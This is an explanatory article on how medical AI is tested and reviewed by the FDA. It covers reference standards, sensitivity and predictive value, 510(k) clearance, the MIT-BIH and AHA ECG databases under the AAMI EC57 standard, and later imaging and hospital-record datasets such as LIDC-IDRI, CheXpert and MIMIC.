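# Public benchmark datasets and the testing of FDA-regulated medical AI

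## How medical AI is tested and how the FDA reviews it

A benchmark dataset is a fixed collection of cases with agreed correct answers that researchers use to score different algorithms in the same way. In medicine, the cases are patient data such as X-rays, electrocardiograms (ECGs), photographs of tissue, and hospital records. Research groups have shared such collections for decades, mainly to compare methods. The collections also matter to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what diagnostic software companies may sell in the United States and looks closely at how the software performed on a set of test cases. In a few fields, especially heart rhythm analysis from ECGs, shared recordings became part of the tests that companies report to the agency. In other fields, a company usually gathers its own test cases, and outsiders rarely see them.

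### From X-rays to a test set

Suppose a small company wants to sell a program that finds pneumothorax on chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and it can make the lung collapse. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reported that the FDA had cleared one similar product, which marks several kinds of suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays.

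The company signs agreements with three hospitals and receives 60,000 X-rays, along with each patient's age and sex, the reason for the exam and the model of the X-ray machine. It will need those details later to check whether the program fails on, for example, X-rays from portable machines or of elderly women.

Next, someone has to decide which X-rays show a pneumothorax. The answer the company treats as correct is called the reference standard (machine-learning papers often say "ground truth"). The company could take it from the hospital radiologist's original report, which costs almost nothing but keeps any errors in that report. It could have three radiologists read each image separately, then settle their disagreements. Or it could use a CT scan from the same day. CT shows small pneumothoraces far better than X-rays do, but doctors tend to order it for sicker patients, so the collection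 would no longer resemble typical chest X-rays. The choice affects the final score because the score only measures agreement with the reference standard.

The company then divides its X-rays into training, tuning and test data. It fits the model to the training data, and its engineers use the tuning data to choose among versions of the model. They should use the test data only to measure the finished model, because a model picked for doing well on certain cases will look better on those cases than on new ones. All of a patient's X-rays have to go into the same part, or the test will include patients whose X-rays were also used to develop the model. Even then, a random split is a limited test because the test images come from the same machines and hospital routines as the training images. Training on two hospitals and testing on the third is stricter. External validation means testing on patients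 from places or periods that contributed no data to development.

"Validation" means different things to machine-learning researchers and the FDA. Researchers commonly call the data used to tune a model a "validation set". Under the FDA's rules on device quality, validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance on what to put in a submission, therefore has separate sections on model development and validation. If a company reports "validation on 5,000 images" and means tuning, the FDA would not count that step as validation.

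### What the scores mean

The program gives each X-ray a number between 0 and 1, and the company picks a threshold above which the program flags the image. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the program flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so either figure means little without the other.

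The area under the curve (AUC) is measured on a plot of sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the program scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because it covers all thresholds, the AUC is useful for comparing algorithms, but it is less useful to a hospital, which has to work with one threshold.

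A radiologist looking at a flagged X-ray has a different question, namely how likely the flag is to be right. The answer is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are truly diseased (ECG standards call it positive predictivity). It depends heavily on how common the disease is among the cases. Take a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and run it on 1,000 X-rays:

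| | Half the cases diseased | 1% of cases diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased cases | 500 | 10 |
| Diseased cases flagged | 450 | 9 |
| Healthy cases flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 450 of 500, or 90% | 9 of 108, or about 8% |

In general, with prevalence meaning the share of cases that are diseased:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

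The program is the same in both columns. At 1% prevalence, healthy cases outnumber diseased ones 99 to 1, so if the program wrongly flags a tenth of the healthy cases, the false positives far outnumber the true positives.

Test sets often look more like the left-hand column because diseased cases can be scarce. If 1% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, a company needs about 10,000 X-rays to find 100 diseased cases. Even 100 cases give an imprecise estimate. If a program catches 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is roughly 83% to 94%. So developers enrich the test set, adding diseased cases until the estimate is precise enough. Enrichment by itself does not change sensitivity, specificity or AUC, but it means that a positive predictive value calculated directly from the test set can't be used to predict what a hospital will see.

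But the added cases are seldom a representative sample of the disease. Suppose the program catches 98% of large pneumothoraces and 70% of small ones. Its sensitivity is about 92% on a test set where 80% of the diseased cases are large, and about 78% on one where 30% are large. If a rival program reports 85% on its own X-rays, readers can't tell from the reported sensitivities alone which program is better.

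These figures describe the program working alone, which regulators call standalone performance. When a product is meant to help doctors read images, the FDA generally also wants to know how it performs when doctors use it. Companies test this with a reader study, in which radiologists interpret the same cases with and without the program. A shared dataset can supply the images for such a study, but the company still needs radiologists to read them.

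### When software is a device, and how it gets to market

US law treats software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded software for hospital administration, general wellness, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. It also excluded some "clinical decision support" software that gives a doctor a recommendation and lets the doctor check the basis for it. This last exclusion does not cover software that analyzes medical images or signals such as ECGs, so the pneumothorax program is a device.

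The FDA's review process depends on a device's risk, which it classifies as class I (low), class II (moderate) or class III (high). Most AI-enabled devices so far have been class II. These usually go through a 510(k) notification, named after a section of the statute, in which the company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees that they are equivalent, it "clears" the device.

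If a new kind of device has low or moderate risk and no predicate, its maker can ask for a De Novo classification. This creates a new device type with its own requirements ("special controls"), and later products can use the first one as a predicate. In one De Novo order, FDA (2026) placed in class II a type of machine-learning software that takes measurements on radiology images. Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the maker to produce its own clinical evidence.

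Most AI devices are authorized through the 510(k) route. In the second quarter of 2026, the FDA authorized 86 AI devices, 84 through 510(k) and two through De Novo, by the count of the consultancy Innolitics. The predicate need not contain any AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 and found that more than a third descended from devices without AI. Especially in radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device in the chain to the next, which the study describes as a safety concern. Equivalence to a predicate therefore does not guarantee that anyone tested the two products on similar cases.

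The FDA made it clearer how much performance testing matters in a 510(k) review when it turned down a petition from the Australian company Harrison.ai in 2026. The petition would have let some manufacturers skip the 510(k) for four types of radiology software, including programs that mark suspected findings and programs that alert doctors to urgent cases. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* summarizes the agency's reply of April 1. The FDA had looked at all the 510(k)s it cleared under one product code over several years. It had put every one of them on hold at some point, each time partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results, even though the manufacturer often already had a similar device on the market. This is the agency's own account of a single product code, so it does not give a rate for AI devices in general.

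The reply also argued that radiologists would not easily notice when a program goes wrong. In a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. In September 2026 the FDA kept the 510(k) requirement in place, as PYMNTS's *FDA Keeps Radiology AI Revenue Tied to Premarket Clearance* (2026) reported.

Technical standards can determine part of the testing in advance. A recognized consensus standard is one that the FDA has listed in a public database, typically written by a committee of engineers, clinicians and manufacturers. Using one is voluntary. A company that follows it may send the FDA a declaration of conformity, and the FDA recommends attaching the supporting documents. If a standard names a dataset to test on, that dataset becomes part of FDA review, which is how the ECG recordings came to be used there.

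### What the public can see

After clearing a device, the FDA normally publishes a 510(k) summary. It names the company, the device and the predicate, describes the device and its intended use, compares its technology with the predicate's, and summarizes the tests that support the claim of equivalence. For the pneumothorax program, a good summary would include the number of test X-rays, where they came from, the reference standard, and the sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, but not the X-rays themselves. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's web page listing such devices, warns that the summaries leave out most of what a company may submit.

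The FDA's list had 1,614 entries after its September 4, 2026 update, with decisions up to June 29, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About three quarters are in radiology. The imaging vendor RT Medical counted 1,164 radiology devices among the 1,524 listed through the first quarter of 2026 (76%), and IntuitionLabs counted 135 among the 181 with decision dates in the first half of the year (75%). Some sources still give lower totals, such as 1,451 for the end of 2025, mostly because they use older versions of the list.

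The FDA's list has 42 devices authorized in the two decades up to 2015 and 335 authorized in 2025 alone. Comparing old versions of the list with new ones is risky because the FDA often adds devices long after it authorizes them. The October 2023 version had 691 devices, while the September 2026 version has 807 for the same period. The list is also incomplete. FDA staff find devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries, so they can miss a product whose summary never mentions AI.

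### Who may use the data, and why share it

Test data can be open, credentialed or sequestered. Anyone can download open data. Credentialed data are available to users whom the holder has approved and who have signed an agreement, which typically bars them from trying to identify patients. Sequestered data are hidden from developers, who submit their algorithm to a third party that runs it on the data and returns the score. Open data are the easiest for outsiders to check, but also the easiest to train on, accidentally or deliberately, which would make them unsuitable for testing. Sequestration guards against this, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the labels.

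The basic argument for sharing test datasets is that it would make results comparable. Nobody could compare the sensitivities of the two pneumothorax programs, but if both companies ran their programs on the same X-rays with the same reference standard, the difference in case mix would disappear, and the FDA could compare a new device directly with its predicate. Outside researchers who doubt a published result could also rerun the test on a shared dataset, which they can't do with only a 510(k) summary.

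Testing is also expensive. If three radiologists each read 10,000 X-rays at one minute per image, they spend 500 hours on labeling, not counting the cost of access to the images or a reader study. A large maker of X-ray machines, with hospitals as customers, can bear this expense more easily than a start-up. The expense also tends to recur with each new product. Carey reported that, in the FDA's view, the methods for assembling a representative dataset and choosing a reference standard for one disease may not work for another. With a shared test set, one group does this work for each disease and every developer can use the result.

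## How shared heart recordings became a required test

In heart monitoring, developers have been able to test on another group's labeled recordings since 1980. An ECG traces the heart's electrical activity. Each normal beat appears on it as a sharp spike called the QRS complex, which marks the contraction of the ventricles, the heart's two lower chambers. Arrhythmias, or abnormal rhythms, vary in severity. A ventricular ectopic beat, an extra beat that starts in the ventricles, is often harmless. In ventricular fibrillation, the ventricles only quiver and pump almost no blood, and the patient dies within minutes without treatment.

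By the 1970s, doctors were recording far more of the heart's electrical signal than they could read. The Holter recorder, a portable tape machine usually worn for a day, captures about 100,000 beats in that time. Engineers began building computers to search the tapes for abnormal beats, or to monitor hospital patients and sound an alarm. But if each group tested its program on its own tapes, nobody could compare the results.

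### Two collections of tapes

*Development of an ECG Database for Arrhythmia Detector Evaluation* (Ripley and Oliver, 1977) described one plan to fix this. Washington University, supervised by the American Heart Association (AHA), would gather recordings, mostly Holter tapes from research studies there and at other institutions. A committee of scientists from several institutions would choose the final contents, and a panel of ECG experts would label every beat. The AHA database became available in 1982. Its 80 records fall into eight groups of ten, ranging from patients with no ventricular ectopic beats to patients with ventricular fibrillation.

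Meanwhile, a group at MIT was working on some of the first arrhythmia monitors to use microcomputers. According to PhysioNet's *A Brief History*, its members saw that shared recordings would give everyone a basis for comparing algorithms. (PhysioNet is a website, founded in 1999, that distributes physiological recordings.) The group began working with Boston's Beth Israel Hospital in 1975 and finished the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database in 1980, two years before the AHA finished its own.

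The 48 half-hour excerpts in the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database came from a hospital's collection of about 4,000 day-long Holter recordings from 1975 to 1979, according to two of the database's creators (Moody and Mark, 2005, *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database*). Roughly 60% of the recordings were from inpatients. The group picked 23 excerpts at random and chose the other 25 because they contained uncommon but clinically important arrhythmias.

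A purely random sample of this size would have been almost useless for the most dangerous rhythms. A document on the FDA's website describes a newer database of consecutive intensive-care patients, in which 22 of about 5,300 patients had ventricular fibrillation. At that rate, 48 random patients would include 0.2 cases on average. But because cases were chosen by hand, users can't estimate from the older database how common an arrhythmia is, and Moody and Mark warn them not to try.

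The group first had a program mark the beats in each recording. Two cardiologists then independently corrected the marks and added labels for rhythm and signal quality, settling disagreements by consensus. The resulting reference standard of about 110,000 beat labels still contained errors. File dates on PhysioNet show new label files for nine of the 48 records since 1992. The most recent correction, in 2018, moved one beat label by about a tenth of a second. Wide use probably helps expose such errors, since a developer whose program scores lower because of a wrong label has a reason to report it.

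The group distributed the database on tape, then on CD-ROM from 1989. PhysioNet put about half of the recordings online for free in 1999 and the rest in 2005. Moody and Mark (2001), in *The impact of the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database*, estimated that about 500 sites had used it since 1980. They also partly credit it and the AHA database with getting manufacturers of arrhythmia analyzers to compete on objectively measured performance. They are not neutral about their own database, and nobody knows what the manufacturers would have done without it. But within a few years manufacturers helped write a common test based on these recordings, which fits Moody and Mark's account.

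### A standard built on the recordings

In 1987 the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which publishes standards for medical devices, issued a recommended practice for testing programs that detect ventricular arrhythmias. AAMI replaced it in 1998 with *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST-segment measurement algorithms*, usually called EC57:1998. It also covered heart rate variability, extra beats that start above the ventricles (supraventricular beats), and the ST segment, the stretch of the trace just after the spike. A shift in the ST segment can mean that the heart muscle is short of blood.

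George Moody co-chaired the working group that developed EC57. The other members came from hospitals and universities, from manufacturers such as Siemens and SpaceLabs that would take the test, and from the FDA, which would review the results. AAMI noted that the presence of federal staff did not amount to an endorsement.

EC57 names five databases:

| Database | Records | Length of each | Required for testing |
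|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 80 | 35 minutes | Beat detection, ventricular ectopic beats, ventricular fibrillation |
| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | 48 | 30 minutes | The same, plus supraventricular beats and atrial fibrillation |
| European Society of Cardiology ST-T | 90 | 2 hours | ST segment |
| Noise Stress Test | 12 | 30 minutes | Beat detection, ventricular and supraventricular beats, atrial fibrillation |
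| Creighton University | 35 | 8 minutes | Ventricular fibrillation |

Few devices need testing on all five databases. If a company makes no claim about fibrillation or the ST segment, it can skip the Creighton and European recordings. The Noise Stress Test records are MIT-BIH recordings with measured amounts of noise added, so they include no new patients.

AAMI wanted the databases to be publicly available, but not all are free. According to MEDTEQ's *IEC 60601-2-47 (AAMI/ANSI EC 57) Databases*, developers can download four of them from PhysioNet but have to buy the AHA database from its distributor, ECRI. PhysioNet offers the European recordings for non-commercial use only and refers companies to an institute in Italy.

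EC57 has no pass mark. AAMI explained that minimum acceptable performance was still hard to define years after the databases came out. A doctor has to review the output anyway, and how many errors are tolerable depends on how much checking that doctor is willing to do.

### How the test works

The tester plays each record to the program from beginning to end, without rewinding, and nobody may step in to help. AAMI pointed out that with human help almost any device could get a perfect score, and the test would only measure the operator's skill and persistence. The first five minutes of each record are an unscored learning period in which the program can adjust to the patient. The program's output is saved in the same file format as the cardiologists' labels, and free software compares the two.

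The software pairs beats by time, and EC57 allows a difference of up to 150 milliseconds. If the cardiologists marked a beat at 10.00 seconds and the program marked one at 10.08 seconds, the two match. If the program marked it at 10.20 seconds instead, that counts as two errors, a missed beat and a false detection.

After pairing the beats, the software counts every combination of labels, such as beats that the cardiologists called ventricular and the program called normal. For ventricular ectopic beats, the main results are sensitivity and positive predictivity. EC57 leaves a few ambiguous beats out of positive predictivity, such as a normal beat merged with a ventricular one, so calling them ventricular doesn't affect a program's score. For beat detection alone, EC57 uses positive predictivity instead of specificity because you can't sensibly count the moments when a program correctly detected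 nothing.

EC57 excludes two AHA records and four MIT-BIH records from all the overall figures, so a complete test covers 78 AHA records and 44 MIT-BIH records. The six excluded records come from patients with pacemakers, and the original tapes did not capture pacemaker pulses well enough for devices that look for them. EC57 also leaves ventricular fibrillation out of the beat matching, since fibrillation has no distinct beats to match. A separate test checks whether the program detected each episode, how much of the episode it covered, and how long it took to respond.

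Several rules make it harder for a company to overstate how well its program works. A company that uses any record from a database must report results for all the eligible ones, so it can't select the easy patients. A program may suspend its analysis when the signal is too noisy, but the company must then report how long the analysis was off and what share of beats it missed. Some loopholes remain. In its guide to the test, PhysioNet describes one that affects certain measures of heart rate variability. A tester could shrink the percentage error to almost nothing by adding a huge number to every measurement. This would comply with the letter of the standard, and the main deterrent is that the tester must also report the average measurement, which would be absurdly high.

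The company reports results for each record and then combines them. It can pool all the beats, so that each beat counts equally, or average the records, so that each patient counts equally. (AAMI calls these "gross" and "average" statistics.) The two can differ enormously:

| | Abnormal beats | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | 1,000 | 990 | 99% |
| Record B | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Pooled | 1,010 | 992 | 98.2% |
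| Averaged | | | 59.5% |

The pooled figure hides the program's failure on patient B, but a single beat can change the average much more. If the program had found one more beat in record B, the average would have risen to 64.5%, while the pooled figure would have risen by only a tenth of a point. For this reason, AAMI mostly required pooled figures, though it considered the spread of results across records a somewhat better guide to how a program would do on the next patient. The 20% is visible in the record-by-record results.

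### How the FDA uses the standard

In October 2003 the FDA put arrhythmia detectors and alarms in class II, with a guidance document as the special control. In that document, *Arrhythmia Detector and Alarm* (2003), the agency told companies to follow EC57:1998 when testing how well their algorithms detect beats, or to describe their alternative method and its limitations. A company must address the risks the FDA identified but may do so another way if that gives equal assurance, so the EC57 test is not strictly required.

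The FDA also set conditions that go beyond EC57. A company should test on at least two databases, not including the one it used to develop the algorithm. At least three cardiologists should have labeled the rhythms. Taken literally, this rules out the MIT-BIH database, since only two cardiologists reviewed each of its records, but the FDA plainly did not mean to exclude it. For a database not in EC57, the company has to explain in detail how its creators compiled it.

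The FDA said it would generally not need a clinical study for these devices, though it might ask for clinical data if the design, technology or intended use differed from those of earlier devices. A manufacturer with a conventional monitor could thus use existing patient recordings to show that its algorithm worked, instead of running its own study.

The guidance is still the special control in the regulation, as reproduced in Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.1025*, and it still cites the 1998 edition of EC57. AAMI has since replaced that edition with *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement* (2012), known as EC57:2012, which it reaffirmed in 2020. An International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for portable ECG systems, IEC 60601-2-47, also has a section on algorithm testing and refers to the same databases. The current edition, IEC (2012),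 has a "stability date" of 2026, until which the text is meant to stay unchanged, so a revision may be coming.

Companies now cite both 2012 standards. AccurKardia did so for ECG analysis software that the FDA cleared in December 2025, and its 510(k) summary describes both as FDA-recognized. The company compared the new version of its software with the old one, which was the predicate. It reported that the 95% confidence interval for every measure lay within the margin it had set for equivalence. Shared recordings are well suited to this kind of comparison, but the summary doesn't give the margins or scores or identify the recordings.

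A February 2026 summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *SafeBeat Rx App* (2026), names the databases used to test an app that measures ECG intervals with machine learning. The app has no alarm and falls under a different regulation, so the 2003 special controls don't apply to it, but the company still tested its beat detection under the IEC standard. The summary lists the AHA database, the Noise Stress Test database and the "MIT-BIH Normal Sinus Rhythm dataset". The last name may be a slip, because the standard uses the MIT-BIH *Arrhythmia* Database. The Normal Sinus Rhythm Database is a separate collection from people without significant arrhythmias, and finding beats in it should be easier. Readers can't check which one the company used, because it describes the results only as "effective" and gives no scores.

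### What 47 patients can't show

The 48 MIT-BIH records come from 47 people, 25 men and 22 women, all recorded by one Boston hospital in the late 1970s. The records contain 110,000 beats, but beats from the same heart tend to resemble each other, so the sample size for judging how a program will do on a new patient is closer to 47 than to 110,000.

Some heart problems appear in only a few of the shared recordings. AAMI counted nine MIT-BIH records with conduction disturbances (faults in how the signal spreads through the heart) and three with junctional rhythms, in which the beat starts near the border between the upper and lower chambers. It doubted that anyone could measure accuracy with confidence on so few records. It also saw a need for a modern database of pacemaker recordings that includes examples of malfunctions.

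Four of the five databases come from Holter recordings, and PhysioNet notes that this may favor devices designed for such recordings over those designed for higher-quality signals. It also warns that it is "risky to extrapolate" from the test results to real-world performance, especially if developers also used the recordings to build the algorithm. The FDA's rule against testing on development data is meant to prevent such reuse, but it is hard to enforce when the data are public, and even honest developers can get misleading results by using the same test set repeatedly.

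AAMI was just as blunt in EC57, calling the results "uncertain indicators of performance in clinical settings". I would give these warnings a lot of weight because they come from the organizations that distribute the recordings and wrote the test.

Companies can get around the small number of patients in shared databases by collecting their own recordings. VitalConnect tested its arrhythmia software on 3,309 patients from seven US sites, about 70 times as many people as in the MIT-BIH database, according to Innolitics' *VitalRhythm* (2025). But the recordings belong to the company, so competitors can't run their programs on them and compare results as they could with shared data.

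### Beats from one patient in both training and test data

AAMI wrote EC57 for testing finished algorithms and included no rules for dividing a database into training and test data. Many researchers now both train and test algorithms on the MIT-BIH database. Some split it by beat, shuffling all the beats together and then using perhaps 70% for training and 30% for testing.

Splitting each patient's beats between the training and test data makes the test far too easy. A half-hour record has about 2,300 beats. With a 70:30 split, about 1,600 of them go into the training data with the cardiologists' labels attached, and the other 700 go into the test data. A model can then do well by learning what this patient's abnormal beats look like, which doesn't help it with other patients. A real monitor also receives a patient's earlier beats, which is why EC57 has a learning period, but without a cardiologist's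 labels.

The remedy is to split the data by patient. *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which de Chazal and colleagues proposed. It leaves out the four pacemaker records and uses 22 of the others for training and 22 for testing. One neural network in the review had an accuracy of 98.26% with a 70:30 split, but 92.07% on beats from new patients.

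Even 92% accuracy is only slightly better than calling every beat normal. In de Chazal's test half, 44,259 of the 49,712 beats are normal, so a program that did this would be 89% accurate without finding any arrhythmias. This is why EC57 has separate figures for each type of abnormal beat.

De Chazal's split also has a small leak. Records 201 and 202 come from the same person, but 201 is in the training half and 202 is in the test half. Moody and Mark advise keeping them together. One record out of 22 probably doesn't change the overall score much, though it could matter for a rhythm that only a few patients have.

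Silva and colleagues looked at 122 papers published from 2017 to 2024 and found that only a minority dealt properly with practical constraints such as separating training patients from test patients and running on low-power hardware. Few combined AAMI's recommendations with a split by patient. The sample consisted of 100 highly cited papers and 22 on low-power hardware, so it doesn't represent the whole field, but it shows that the problem is common in influential work. It also isn't direct evidence about products on the market. A company that trains on its own patients and tests on the MIT-BIH database has no overlap between the two groups. But when a paper reports 99% accuracy on this database, the first thing to check is how the researchers split the data.

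### Why a public benchmark was workable here

It helped that the question was narrow and could be answered from the recording alone. Two cardiologists looking at a trace can usually agree on whether a beat is there and where in the heart it started, without a biopsy or years of follow-up. Their labels also remain valid even though recorders have improved since 1979, because ventricular ectopic beats themselves have not changed.

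People also had to build the databases without expecting to sell them. According to PhysioNet, the AHA, MIT-BIH and European databases each took large teams more than five years. The MIT group and Washington University agreed on compatible file formats, which made it practical to run one program on both collections. After that, manufacturers, hospitals and the FDA had to agree on details as small as the 150-millisecond window for counting a match, because companies that counted matches differently would have produced scores that nobody could compare.

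The programs of the time were probably also easier to test this way. In 2003 the FDA wrote that most arrhythmia detectors worked by extracting features of each beat, matching beats to templates, or both. Engineers could still tune such a program to the test recordings, but it had much less capacity to memorize recordings from 47 patients than a modern neural network has.

The benchmark tested only the algorithm, while other standards covered the alarms, the electrical safety and the rest of the device. Doctors were expected to check the output, and the FDA could still ask for clinical data when a company submitted something new.

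## How later datasets of images, genomes and hospital records were built and opened

Later groups found it harder to label shared data than the ECG teams had. Radiologists often disagree about whether a spot on a lung scan matters, and few institutions can afford to have specialists reread 100,000 X-rays. Five well-known collections show how different groups handled this:

| Collection | Who paid | Patients | Labels | Who may use it |
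|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDC-IDRI | National Cancer Institute and imaging companies | 1,010 people at seven US centers | Four radiologists per CT scan | Anyone who gives credit |
| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health (NIH) | More than 30,000 at NIH's research hospital | Software reading radiology reports | Anyone |
| CheXpert | A Stanford research center | 65,240 at Stanford Hospital | Software for training data, radiologists for test data | Non-commercial researchers; companies need a license |
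| MIMIC-III | NIH | More than 40,000 at one Boston hospital | The hospital's own records | Approved users, for scientific research |
| Genome in a Bottle | Mainly the US standards agency, NIST | Seven people | Agreement among sequencing methods | Anyone |

### Four radiologists for each lung scan

In April 2000 the National Cancer Institute invited institutions to build a shared collection of lung CT scans. Developers would use it to train and test programs that find nodules, small rounded spots that are sometimes early cancers. Five universities started work in 2001. In 2004 the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a charity that raises private money for NIH projects, brought in two cancer centers and eight companies, including GE, Philips and Siemens. The companies' money helped expand the collection to 1,018 scans (Armato, McLennan and colleagues, 2011, *The Lung Image Database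 Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)*).

According to the published abstract, the NCI started the project with the FDA's "active participation". NIST's website lists the same paper under Fenimore, Armato and colleagues, with an abstract in which the NCI and the FDA started the project together. The body of the paper supports the first version, since the NCI issued the call and made the grants. An FDA scientist co-authored the paper, which credits Robert Wagner, who worked on imaging statistics at the FDA for decades, with laying the foundation for the statistical design. The FDA's involvement did not commit it to accepting test results from the collection.

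The scans came from ordinary care and cancer screening, so they include many scanner models and settings. Radiologists at each center chose scans with no more than about six nodules between 3 and 30 millimeters across. Because the scans were selected this way, researchers cannot use the collection to estimate how common nodules are. The hand-picked half of the MIT-BIH recordings has the same kind of limitation.

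Four radiologists, each at a different institution, then read every scan twice. In the blinded round, each worked alone and marked anything that looked like a nodule, outlining those of 3 millimeters or more. In the unblinded round, each saw the other three radiologists' anonymized marks and could keep, change or delete their own marks or add new ones. They did not have to reach a consensus. The organizers had declined to define "nodule" because they doubted that a verbal definition was possible.

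After both rounds, 2,669 spots had been marked as nodules of 3 millimeters or more by at least one radiologist. Only 928 of these, about 35%, were marked by all four, and 777 were marked by just one. Each radiologist had seen the others' marks by then, so Armato and colleagues treat the lone marks as real differences of opinion rather than nodules that the other three overlooked.

A developer has to decide which of these spots count as correct answers, and that choice can affect the measured result more than any difference between programs. A program that found 900 of the 928 unanimous nodules and 600 of the other 1,741 would have a sensitivity of 97% if only unanimous nodules counted and 56% if any radiologist's mark were enough. Two companies could both report sensitivity "on LIDC-IDRI" and have measured different things. The ECG standard EC57 had set rules for this sort of detail, but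 the lung collection came only with advice to report the choices made.

A developer also can't learn from the radiologists' opinions whether a nodule was cancer. The centers collected diagnoses for 268 of the scans, but recorded them by patient rather than by nodule. A company could use the collection to support a claim that its program finds nodules, but would need other data for a claim about malignancy.

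The Cancer Imaging Archive now hosts the scans, which anyone can download for free, and asks users to credit the NCI and the foundation. The organizers considered withholding some scans for a blind test but decided against it because they couldn't foresee every use and didn't want to restrict researchers. Developers have therefore had access to all the answers since the collection's release.

### Labels taken from radiology reports

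Deep-learning projects in the 2010s needed tens of thousands of images, and four expert readings per case would have been far too expensive. Members of the public had been paid to label photo datasets, but laypeople can't label X-rays. Hospitals already had a cheap source of expert opinion in the report a radiologist had written about each image.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) at NIH used software to label the chest X-rays in ChestX-ray8 from radiologists' reports. They soon expanded the dataset to 112,120 images and 14 findings and renamed it ChestX-ray14. The software searched the reports for disease names, then used grammatical rules to discard findings that the radiologist had ruled out. In "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", for example, the rules had to apply "clear of" to all three findings.

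The team checked the software against people's readings of 900 of the same reports. About 94% of the findings it extracted were right, and it extracted about 94% of the findings in the reports. On reports from another source, fewer than half of its pneumonia labels were right, though that test contained few pneumonia cases. Both checks compared the software's labels with the text of the reports, so they couldn't detect a radiologist's mistakes or omissions. Later audits compared such labels with the images.

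The X-rays date from 1992 to 2015 and come from the NIH Clinical Center, where patients enroll in research studies. NIH (2017) noted that many of these patients had advanced lung disease, so a program's results on their images may not carry over to an ordinary emergency room. NIH put almost no conditions on use. Ronald Summers, the senior researcher, told AuntMinnie that NIH was releasing the images with "no holds barred" (*NIH opens massive x-ray database to propel AI research*).

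Stanford's CheXpert, released in 2019, has 224,316 X-rays taken between 2002 and 2017. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, also extracted labels from reports, but their software allows for doubt by labeling each of 14 observations as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaving it blank if the report doesn't mention it. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" counts as uncertain. Radiologists hedge so often that uncertain labels for pneumonia outnumber positive ones by more than three to one in the training data (15,658 to 4,576). A developer's decision about how to handle uncertain labels can therefore matter more than the choice of model.

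For its test data, the Stanford group had eight radiologists label 500 patients' exams directly from the images, without using the reports. The majority vote of five radiologists became the reference standard, and the group compared its program with the other three. Along with the training data, the group released another 200 exams for tuning, labeled by three radiologists. It kept the test set private, and developers had to submit their programs to get a score.

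For the pneumothorax company in the first section, the public part of CheXpert would be almost useless as a test. *Structured dataset documentation* (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021) counts eight images with a pneumothorax, and none with a fracture, among the 234 that radiologists labeled for tuning. Even if a program flagged all eight, and they came from eight different patients, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 63% to 100%. The training part has 19,448 images labeled positive for pneumothorax, but software assigned those labels.

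Researchers in Boston ran the same Stanford software on the 377,110 images of MIMIC-CXR, another public collection. Training a program on one collection and testing it on the other is a fair test of whether it works at a second hospital, but it doesn't test the labels well, because a mistake in the software's rules will appear in both collections and a program can be scored as correct for reproducing it. In the later *CheXpert Plus*, Stanford AIMI (the university's center for AI in medicine and imaging) released the reports along with the X-rays, so other groups can extract the labels again with better software.

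### Hospital records behind an agreement

The MIT laboratory and the Boston hospital behind the first ECG database also built the best-known collection of hospital records, MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). NIH funded most of the work, and Philips, which made the hospital's bedside monitors, was an early partner. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that made MIMIC famous. That version covers 53,423 adult stays in intensive care between 2001 and 2012, with vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, nurses' and doctors' notes, billing codes and dates of death.

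Nobody labeled MIMIC's records for testing, so researchers have to derive labels from the records themselves. To predict which patients will die in the hospital, they can use the recorded deaths, which are about as reliable as medical labels get. To detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they have to build a definition from laboratory values, prescriptions and billing codes, and different researchers may build different ones. MIMIC therefore becomes a benchmark dataset only after someone fixes the task, the patients to include and the split between training and test data, and readers can learn very little from a MIMIC test result reported without those details.

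Records like these are also much harder to make anonymous than an ECG trace. The MIMIC team removed names and other identifiers, searched the notes for any that remained, and shifted each patient's dates by a random amount into the 22nd century. The shift preserves the intervals between events, so a drug given six hours after admission still appears that way. But it hides the calendar year, so a developer can't train on patients from 2005 and test on patients from 2010, which is one form of external validation. Later versions restore some of this information by giving an approximate period for each patient.

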